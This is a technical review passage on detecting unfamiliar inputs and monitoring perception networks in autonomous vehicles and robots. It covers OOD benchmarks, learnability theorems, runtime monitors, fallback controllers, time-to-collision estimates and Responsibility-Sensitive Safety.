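The main benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5* uses the 1,000 categories of ImageNet as the familiar ones. Its "near" test has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories and 5,879 that researchers selected by hand for a dataset called NINCO. Its "far" test uses datasets of wildlife, textures and varied web photographs. For smaller benchmarks, the designers grouped datasets by content, treating other everyday objects as near and handwritten digits as far. ImageNet's 1,000 categories were too diverse for a clear grouping by content, so the designers grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors, which makes near inputs harder partly by definition.

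The table gives the AUROC on each test. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, and AugMix is a training method that mixes distorted copies of images.

| Method | Base model | Near | Far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | ResNet-50 | 0.748 | 0.893 | *OpenOOD v1.5* |
| Largest softmax probability | ResNet-50 | 0.760 | 0.852 | *OpenOOD v1.5* |
| Energy | ResNet-50 | 0.759 | 0.895 | *OpenOOD v1.5* |
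| Mahalanobis | ResNet-50 | 0.554 | 0.743 | *OpenOOD v1.5* |
| Nearest neighbour | ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 0.902 | *OpenOOD v1.5* |
| AugMix with ASH | ResNet-50 | 0.822 | 0.961 | *OpenOOD v1.5* |
| MCM | CLIP | 0.601 | 0.848 | Hu and colleagues |
| NegLabel | CLIP | 0.752 | 0.949 | Hu and colleagues |
| InterNeg | CLIP | 0.822 | 0.967 | Xu and colleagues |
| Prototypes adjusted during use | CLIP | 0.858 | 0.977 | Hu and colleagues |

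Detecting distant inputs has become fairly reliable on this benchmark, but detecting near ones has improved more slowly. Vision-language models alone were not enough. MCM did much worse than an ordinary classifier on near inputs, and InterNeg only equalled AugMix with ASH. Rankings also vary between datasets. Nearest-neighbour scoring had an AUROC of 0.906 on the near test for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, which made it the best method there for use with an already trained classifier. On the near test for ImageNet, it did worse than simple softmax.

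Hu and colleagues report that when the method with the best AUROC is set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepts about 53% of near unfamiliar images and 13% of far ones. If a road had 1,000 familiar objects for every near unfamiliar one, such a detector would raise 50 false alarms for each near unfamiliar object and detect that object slightly less than half the time. That is about 106 false alarms for each unfamiliar object it detected, dangerous or not.

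The comparison with ResNet-50 is also uneven because CLIP learned from so many web images that it had probably seen many of the "unfamiliar" categories. For CLIP, the test is closer to checking whether an image belongs on a given list. An obstacle that nobody has named would be a harder test than the other ImageNet categories in the near test. Those categories take their names from WordNet, the dictionary that also supplies the negative words, although the method for selecting negative words favours those far from the known categories.

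The performance of a method that learns during use also depends on the inputs it receives, and unfamiliar objects may be rare. Xu and colleagues tested mixes ranging from 100 unfamiliar images per familiar one to 1,000 familiar images per unfamiliar one. Across this range, InterNeg outperformed AdaNeg, an earlier method that also adapts during use, but the most lopsided tests contained only ten unfamiliar images.

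A model with a large vocabulary can still misread an unusual image. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an older model, scored 93% on familiar images but 58% and 42% on two unfamiliar sets.

### Faults in the tests

Some test sets have mislabeled familiar images as "unfamiliar", so a detector that correctly accepts one is marked wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites an earlier finding that in some widely used sets, more than half of the images showed objects from known categories. The researchers who found this created NINCO to fix the problem.

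Balachandran found a different fault while testing a detector on scanned documents. The supposedly unfamiliar category, memos, was in the training data. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, which means it tended to rank memos as more familiar than the other documents. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He then devised a check for this kind of leak and applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. It flagged only one pair, and he attributes that flag to the pair being unusually hard rather than to a leak. This fault therefore does not seem to explain the weak near results in the table.

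The standard tests also leave out corrupted and restyled images of known categories. A good detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog while rejecting an animal from a new category. *OpenOOD v1.5* adds such images to the familiar side and calls the task full-spectrum detection. All the methods did considerably worse on it. It is also the more realistic test for a car in fog. But these benchmarks score whole photographs, whereas a car has to find an unfamiliar object in a wide scene. Obstacle benchmarks test that ability.

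### Whether unfamiliarity is learnable

Better methods cannot remove every error, because a detector learns from familiar examples and must then judge inputs of a kind it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm *A*, given *n* familiar examples *S*, satisfies

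E[*R*(*A*(*S*)) − inf *R*(*h*)] ≤ *ε*(*n*), with *ε*(*n*) → 0.

Here *R* is the expected loss from errors, and inf *R*(*h*) is the lowest loss that any available detector could achieve. The algorithm must therefore approach this lowest loss as its training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recognize unfamiliar inputs in general when they may overlap with familiar ones. For example, suppose 10% of familiar inputs are blurred and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. If every unfamiliar input is blurred, the right rule is to reject blurred inputs, because rejecting them causes errors on 5% of all inputs and accepting them causes errors on 50%. If no unfamiliar input is blurred and all are easy to tell apart from familiar ones, rejecting blurred inputs still causes errors on 5%, although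 a perfect detector exists. The familiar examples are identical in both cases, so an algorithm cannot learn which rule to use from more of them.

Fang and colleagues show that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this to help. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that a lack of overlap is not enough even with no restriction on the type of detector and with as many examples as each case requires. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs could lie.

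The same paper also gives the best argument that detection can work despite the theorems. If every familiar input is at least a known distance *τ* from every unfamiliar one, a detector can accept anything within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will reject very few familiar ones. This rule is nearest-neighbour scoring with *k* = 1. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a fixed gap if the two kinds of input do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth distribution.

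The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If familiar inputs fill a range ten times as wide as *τ* along every feature, covering it takes very roughly 100 examples with two features and a million with six. Real images vary in far fewer ways than in this worst case, which may be why detectors work as well as they do. A harder problem is that familiar data cannot confirm the gap, because *τ* depends on inputs that nobody has collected. A clear gap is plausible between road users and handwritten digits, but less so between a pedestrian and a child in a strange costume. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one that works for a kind its designers can describe. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend different algorithms for different situations.

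### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue more directly that feature-based scores measure whether the network represents an input in an unusual way, while logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

Li and colleagues' clearest experiment used a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of those images correctly. When they tested it on images of dogs, Mahalanobis scoring had an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs and the features of the two largely overlapped. To see how much of this problem remains in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that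 a detector would not have in use. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a hard ImageNet test was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. Li and colleagues call this gap irreducible, though a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

Most detectors do worse than the oracle because they lack information about which features matter. Using unfamiliar images to select the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis scoring by more than 0.10 on average. But the combinations that helped with one unfamiliar dataset hurt performance on others.

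Scores based on logits failed in two ways. Familiar images that showed several objects got uncertain predictions because more than one label was right, and the scores distinguished them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The pedestrian pushing a bicycle is the same kind of case. Some unfamiliar inputs also got confident predictions. Across 14 networks, the detectors on average accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

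Several common remedies had drawbacks. Training a network to be unsure about images from outside its known categories improved most detection results but cut accuracy on distorted images of known categories by over 10%. Adding an "unknown" category worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs the network later received. A network that learned this category from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which looked more like porcupines, one of its known categories.

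Modelling how common each input is among familiar data doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs either. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar values, −3 is much rarer than 2, so a score based on rarity would flag −3 first. Yet if both kinds are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, and a value of −3 is almost certainly familiar. How likely an input is to be unfamiliar depends on the ratio of the two distributions, and the familiar data provide only one of them.

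No one appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the critique. Balachandran shows that a faulty benchmark can produce failures that look fundamental, but his corrected tests mostly support the critique. Across 19 settings, a classifier that had seen unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that hadn't seen such examples matched it.

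The best available reply is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, and that newer methods come closer to measuring it. Unfamiliar inputs often have unusual features and uncertain labels, especially when they are far from the known categories, as the results on far inputs show. NegLabel and its successors also compare the known categories with explicit alternatives. This approximates the probability that Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate, and has produced the best results so far on near inputs. But the negative words are still guesses about what will turn up, so they are open to the same objection as the cups and skyscrapers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, question the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs, arguing that a runtime monitor should catch the model's errors whether or not the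 input is unfamiliar.

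## Experiments on monitors and fallback actions in running systems

A runtime monitor watches a model in use and can reject its output or trigger a fallback action, such as slowing down or calling an operator. Many monitors use an unfamiliarity score as the trigger. This trigger makes sense if the model mostly fails on inputs unlike its training data and mostly works on the rest.

### Whether unfamiliarity predicts failure

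Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) the correct one. Out-of-model-scope detection means rejecting inputs outside this set, however familiar they are. An OOD detector can go wrong by this standard even if it recognizes every unfamiliar input. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of some test images, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error caught. The network's errors on ordinary images, meanwhile, would pass straight through.

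To measure the second problem, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones: three datasets of new categories, three distortions such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network. They tested each pairing on two networks, for 54 tests in total. The perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the 18 tests with new categories, and it missed more in the tests with distortions and attacks.

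The size of this gap depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 familiar images with 93% accuracy and also receives 10,000 images from new categories, which it cannot classify correctly. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. If only 100 images come from new categories, it catches 100 of 800, or 12.5%. A test set that is half unfamiliar therefore makes OOD detection look much safer than it would be on a road where unfamiliar objects are rare. The errors it catches may still matter more than the others, because a misclassification that lasts for one camera frame is often harmless, whereas an object from a new category may be misclassified for as long as it is in view.

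Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs were not always the best at catching errors. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the network's features for the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not have a similar lead in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Drawing the boxes only around training images the network had classified correctly raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little loss of precision.

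Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested these monitors on a more realistic task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and added three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits the system was designed for. The second, an OOD monitor, flags images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third applies the box method to the network's internal values. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, by a strict standard for locating the runway.

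The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
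| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 8.2 of the 20.2 percentage points of error, only 1.5 fewer than the monitors caught. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted. On its own, the OOD monitor was barely better than chance, while the out-of-model-scope monitor was nearly twice as good as chance. However, the OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and a more elaborate one might do better.

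The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Light random noise raised the network's error rate to 32%, and the OOD monitor rejected practically every image. It let no errors through, but it also blocked nearly all of the 68% of images that the network had handled correctly. Under heavy noise, the network got 82 of every 100 images wrong, and the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 5 of those errors. Dario and colleagues attribute its poor performance on corrupted images to its reliance on the network's internal values, which the corruption also disturbs. With a medium level of frosted blur, the OOD monitor did worse than rejecting images at random, because the network was wrong on 39% of all images but on only 31% of those the monitor rejected.

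Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitors in sequence because they catch different errors, but conclude that false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use. The figures support both points. Strong corruption in an image is a good reason to distrust the network, but if the image is clear and only slightly unusual, we learn little about whether the network is right.

### Setting a threshold without examples of the threat

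A score becomes a monitor only when someone chooses the threshold for rejecting an input. Researchers often choose it using examples of the same threat that they test on, which a designer preparing for unknown threats can't do. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats, using much the same datasets and attacks as Guérin and colleagues. For each combination they tuned the threshold on four sets of images:

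- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They first chose thresholds that maximized the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of rejections that were errors (precision). In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every test image. This happened because F1 doesn't count the correct answers a monitor accepts. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything scores 0.89, while a monitor that catches 80% of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct answers scores 0.88.

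Dang and colleagues fixed this in two ways. They balanced the numbers of errors and correct answers before computing F1, and they also tried the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0, and the more useful monitor in the example has a g-mean of 0.85.

Tuning on examples of the actual threat worked best. Adding the eight other threats made the results worse, and when those were included, also including the actual threat made no significant difference. For a designer who doesn't know which threat will occur, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean. This also gave a better balance than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions.

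In the case that Dang and colleagues examined closely, more examples of threats made the monitor worse because the threats shifted its scores in different directions. Some strange images got extreme scores although the network classified them correctly, while some attacks caused errors with almost normal scores, so no single threshold suited both.

The recommendation applies to designers who want to balance misses against false alarms. When the two rates are equal, the g-mean gives a percentage point of errors caught the same weight as a percentage point of correct answers kept. A designer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would need a different threshold, and would also have to estimate how often the threat occurs.

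### Predicting a collision instead of an error

A wrong prediction may not harm the system as a whole. Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers treat the accuracy of an out-of-distribution detector as a measure of safety. They point out that autonomous systems can operate safely in unknown situations, although the safety case made before deployment no longer applies.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. They then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Under many settings, the movements became very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up. Changing the pole's mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity and certain pole lengths made the controller perform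 worse.

They therefore built a monitor that predicts whether the system will break a safety rule. For a small simulated race car, it takes the last five positions, speeds and headings, predicts the next five, and calculates the smallest margin by which the car will clear an obstacle:

*ρ* = min over steps *t* and obstacles *i* of *d*(car at *t*, obstacle *i*) − *c*.

Here *d* is distance and *c* is the required clearance. If *c* is 0.3 metres and the predicted closest approach to a wall is 0.5 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. The margin serves as a risk cue because it can be calculated without categorizing the obstacle.

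The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a method that adjusts error margins as results come in. The allowance is large enough to cover all but a fraction *δ*ₜ of past prediction errors, and after each step the method updates that fraction:

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set *δ* to 0.1 and *γ* to 0.005. A failure then lowers the fraction by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two effects cancel when one allowance in ten is too small.

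Tests of the monitor used two simulated cars. One, with 5 of its 21 lidar rays missing, drove along a corridor. The other had trained with one other car on the track and was tested with up to five.

| Test | Method | Collisions predicted | Alarms that were right | Warning, out of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rays | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Missing rays | With allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
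| Missing rays | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Five other cars | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Five other cars | With allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Five other cars | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

With the missing rays, nearly all of the improvement came from retraining the predictor on runs in which it had made large errors. Such retraining prepares a system for a fault only after that fault has occurred.

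The method's guarantee holds however strange the inputs are. Averaged over *T* steps, the allowance is sufficient with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* − (*δ* + *γ*)/(*Tγ*). With the settings in the experiments, this is 0.9 − 21/*T*, or about 80% after 200 steps. For runs of 23 steps or fewer, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Because the guarantee concerns an average, the failures could all occur at the most dangerous moments. In the simulations, the rate of safe operation dropped suddenly at places such as sharp corners.

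Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle without error, which would not be true for a real car in fog.

### Networks that drift toward a constant answer

A monitor is one way to make a system more cautious when it is unsure. Another is to build the caution into the network's own predictions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often drift toward one constant answer. This is usually close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input at all:

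*f** = the constant *f* that minimizes (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ are the *N* training labels and *L* is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is the mix of labels in the training data. If 70% of the training objects were vehicles, 20% pedestrians and 10% bicycles, the prediction for a very strange object would drift toward those percentages.

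Kang and colleagues saw this trend across eight image and text datasets, with several kinds of network and loss. They attribute it to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that respond mainly to patterns common in the training data, then adds a constant called a bias. An unfamiliar image contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Together, the biases produce roughly the best constant answer.

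The house that a height-based classifier took for a truck with near-certainty is an apparent exception to this finding, because it was extreme in height, the only feature the classifier used, and this made the signal larger. A real image can also produce a larger signal if it contains a strong version of a familiar pattern. Kang and colleagues found other exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and cannot yet say when the drift will occur. The drift is also weaker for inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

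They then set the scoring so that the constant answer would be a cautious one. In a test on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a system scored 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the score for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted score. A label chosen without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so its expected score is 0.1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. This is lower than the 0 for abstaining, so the constant answer is to abstain.

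On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, the reward-trained system abstained more often as images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training. The two scored about the same on familiar images, but the reward-trained system's lead grew as images became stranger. Kang and colleagues don't present it as the best available method, and it comes with no guarantee for any particular input.

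The same training would not automatically make a car cautious. Suppose one training situation in 10,000 is a hazard and, as in earlier examples, the benefit of braking for a real hazard is 1,000 times the harm of a needless stop, *C*. On average, always braking would gain 0.1*C* per situation and lose about 1*C*, so the best constant answer is to carry on. If 1% of the training situations were hazards, always braking would gain 10*C* and lose about 1*C*, so the best constant answer would be to brake. Designers could therefore add hazards to the data, but the network would then overestimate the danger of familiar situations unless the designers corrected for the change.

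### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when a complex one is about to do something unsafe. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument depends on the simple controller and the rule for switching to it. Hodge and colleagues describe a design by Musau and colleagues in which the switching rule calculates the states the system could soon reach and gives the simple controller control if any of them looks unsafe.

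Consider the car at 50 km/h on a wet road again, with a complex controller that steers and a simple one that only brakes. The car needs about 19.3 metres to stop, and if the system checks ten times a second, it covers 1.4 metres between checks. At a constant speed, the simple controller therefore has to take over when an obstacle is about 20.7 metres ahead, or 22.7 metres if the distance estimate could be 2 metres too long. Until then, the complex controller can identify the object or steer around it. The rule doesn't depend on a label for the object, so it would also brake for a cloud of exhaust.

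Switching early enough is harder in general than in this example. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, note that many traditional enforcement methods step in only when a system is about to break a rule, which may be too late. Enforcing a rule against collisions is of little use if it starts 5 metres from the obstacle. They survey methods that look further ahead, including "shields". A program builds a shield from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings by working out which actions leave the system able to obey the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the model. The shield then either removes all other actions from the controller's options or replaces them if the controller chooses them.

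The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything in the surroundings that matters to safety. When the surroundings are uncertain, a shield can instead block actions whose probability of staying safe is too low. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields for 43 safety rules in 31 Atari games produced the safest game-playing agents available at the time, but an Atari game is far easier to model than a street. They also describe a method that saves computing by analysing actions while the system runs. The analysis has no time limit, so the method suits systems that can safely pause for the result, unlike a moving car.

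An unrecognized input may be a sign that a system's model no longer fits its surroundings. A method by Fulton and Platzer, also in the survey, addresses this case. While the surroundings behave as the safety proof assumes, the method restricts a learning system to actions that a verified strategy allows. Once they stop doing so, the proof no longer applies and the system may take unsafe actions, though its training can lower the risk by guiding it back toward situations that the model covers.

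### Keeping a fallback plan available

Runtime assurance also needs a backup that is safe when the system switches to it. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticize earlier work for often assuming that such a backup always exists. They give the example of a delivery drone that uses a camera to avoid obstacles. If the camera software fails, the seemingly cautious choice of landing immediately could bring the drone down in trees or on a road.

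They plan the fallback before the drone needs it. They first identify a "recovery set", a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the failed software. A drone sitting still on the ground in a field is in one of these states because it no longer has to see obstacles to avoid them. At every step, the controller makes two plans. One continues the mission using the camera, and the other uses only simpler sensors to reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The controller changes the mission only as much as it must to keep the second plan workable.

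The need to keep a safe landing site within reach restricts what a drone can do even when nothing is wrong. If it flies at 10 metres per second and can fly blind safely for only 20 seconds, it must stay within 200 metres of a field where it can land. In a city with few open spaces, this limit might rule out many direct routes.

A monitor triggers the fallback when it estimates that the camera software's error has exceeded a chosen limit. A looser limit means fewer fallbacks but requires the controller to leave wider margins in normal operation. Sinha and colleagues set the trigger by calibrating any available anomaly score on trial runs. A poor score causes more needless fallbacks but does not invalidate their guarantee.

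Sinha and colleagues tested the fallback system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft estimated its position with a network trained on clear mornings. In 20 runs without the fallback system, rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time. With the fallback system, they could certify safety with a low rate of false alarms, using far fewer examples than the network's original training required.

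The vehicle is guaranteed to obey its safety limits for a whole run with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where the designer chooses *δ*. This guarantee requires a model of how the vehicle moves, known limits on disturbances such as wind, simple sensors that remain accurate when the camera software fails, and calibration runs in the new conditions. An operator can arrange calibration runs in advance for a foreseen change, such as moving an aircraft from American to European runways, but not for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

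Stopping a car does not always put it in a recovery set. A car parked off the road may be safe without working cameras, but one that stops in a freeway lane depends on other drivers to avoid it. Pulling over can also cause harm, as when a robotaxi in San Francisco did so in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

Some newer systems choose the fallback during operation. Hodge and colleagues describe AESOP, a later framework by Sinha and others, which compares the current situation with past experience and uses a large language model to help select a fallback. Another system, FORTRESS, uses such models to suggest fallback goals and plans paths that avoid anything close to a known type of failure. These systems could handle the burning vehicle in Waymo's example better than a fixed rule to stop. But they make the decision depend on identification again, and they could still miss a hazard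 unlike any known failure.

### Asking for help

A system that is unsure can also ask a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this can prevent irreversible mistakes. Their agent makes a long series of decisions and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Most theories of learning add up an agent's losses, which lets it make up for early mistakes later. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, because a single catastrophe can't be undone. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 decisions.

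One theoretical result is that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn under standard theory, and what the agent learns about one input carries over to similar ones, there is an algorithm that asks less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

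The assumption about similar inputs is hard to satisfy for a car. Through a smeared lens, a child and a paper bag may look nearly the same but require opposite actions, so applying an answer about one to the other could be dangerous. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance, and a remote operator looking at the same blurred image may do no better than the software.

The theory limits the number of questions but assumes that each answer arrives before the agent has to act. If an operator takes five seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. Unless the car detects the problem from far away, it has to slow down or stop before the answer arrives.

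## Experiments on detecting an obstacle without naming it

To slow down for something it has not identified, a car needs software that can measure the danger in another way, mainly from geometry. The software can check whether something fills the space the car is about to enter, estimate how soon the car will get there, and compare the distance with the car's stopping distance.

### Time to collision

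If an object is at distance *d* and the gap closes at speed *v*, the time to collision is *d*/*v*. A stationary object 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, is about 2.2 seconds away.

A single camera measures neither distance nor speed, but it can still give the time. An object of width *w* takes up an angle of about *θ* = *w*/*d* radians in the image. As the car approaches, this angle grows at a rate of *wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

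(*w*/*d*) / (*wv*/*d*²) = *d*/*v*.

The width cancels out, so the software can calculate the time left without the object's size or identity. Suppose the object is half a metre wide and the camera has 2,000 pixels per radian. At 30 metres the object is 33.3 pixels wide, and a tenth of a second later it is 1.62 pixels wider. The time left is therefore 0.1 × 33.3/1.62, or about 2.1 seconds.

Such small changes are hard to measure. If the measured growth is off by half a pixel either way, the estimate can be anything from 1.6 to 3.0 seconds. With images half a second apart, the same error gives a range of 1.6 to 1.7 seconds, but the car has travelled another 7 metres.

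*Binary TTC* (2021) describes a network that has an easier task, detecting whether each part of the scene has grown by more than a set factor between two images. For images a tenth of a second apart, growth of more than 5% means that the object is less than 2 seconds away. The method's formula assumes flat surfaces that face the camera and do not rotate, but a cyclist who turns from end-on to side-on can grow in the image without coming closer.

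The result is the time until the object draws level with the camera, even if the two will not collide. For example, the calculation gives a time to collision for a lamp post beside the road. The software therefore also has to check the object's direction, because an object on a collision course appears to grow while staying in roughly the same direction.

No single time limit suits all speeds. A car travelling at *v* m/s that brakes at *b* m/s² needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so it has to start braking when the time to collision is *v*/(2*b*). With *b* = 5, this is 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.8 seconds at 100 km/h.

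### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Time to collision also fails for a car that follows another at the same speed. The gap isn't closing, so the time is infinite even if the cars are only 5 metres apart. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a rule that covers this case. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its minimum following distance is

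*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the car's own speed and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst: the car ahead brakes as hard as *B*, while the car behind speeds up at *a* for its whole response time *ρ* and then brakes at only *b*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8. The safe distance is about 17 metres. If the object ahead is stationary, the last term disappears and the distance rises to 29 metres, so an object 30 metres ahead is almost at the limit. A system that took one more second to identify the object before responding would have a *ρ* of 1.5 seconds and need 52 metres.

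When the distance becomes unsafe, the car must brake at a rate of at least *b* after the response time, and keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. The proof relies on the distance becoming unsafe before any collision, and on the response starting early enough to prevent one.

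The rule uses worst cases, so the software does not have to estimate what other road users intend, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out. This also makes the car more cautious, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required responses can be harsh on comfort and fuel efficiency. If *B* were infinite, a car would have to treat everything ahead as if it stood still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values.

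The formula doesn't include the object's category, but reasonable values for the formula depend on it. A car can't stop instantly from 50 km/h, but a crate that falls off a truck may nearly do so, and a dog can turn around. For an unrecognized object, designers have to choose between using very cautious values and guessing what the object can do. The proof also covers only driving decisions, so it doesn't help if the sensors miss the object.

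### Occupancy maps

An occupancy map divides the space around a vehicle into cells and records which are filled. According to *Occupancy World Model for Robots* (2025), current systems predict both whether a cell is filled and what fills it. A planner can avoid filled cells without using the prediction of what fills them.

*Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common benchmark, Occ3D-nuScenes. Its map reaches 40 metres in each horizontal direction and from 1 metre below the origin to 5.4 metres above it, divided into 640,000 cells that are 0.4 metres on each side. With the braking assumed above and no delay, a car can stop within 40 metres from 72 km/h but not from freeway speeds. The cells are also coarse, so a plank 10 centimetres thick fills only a quarter of a cell's height.

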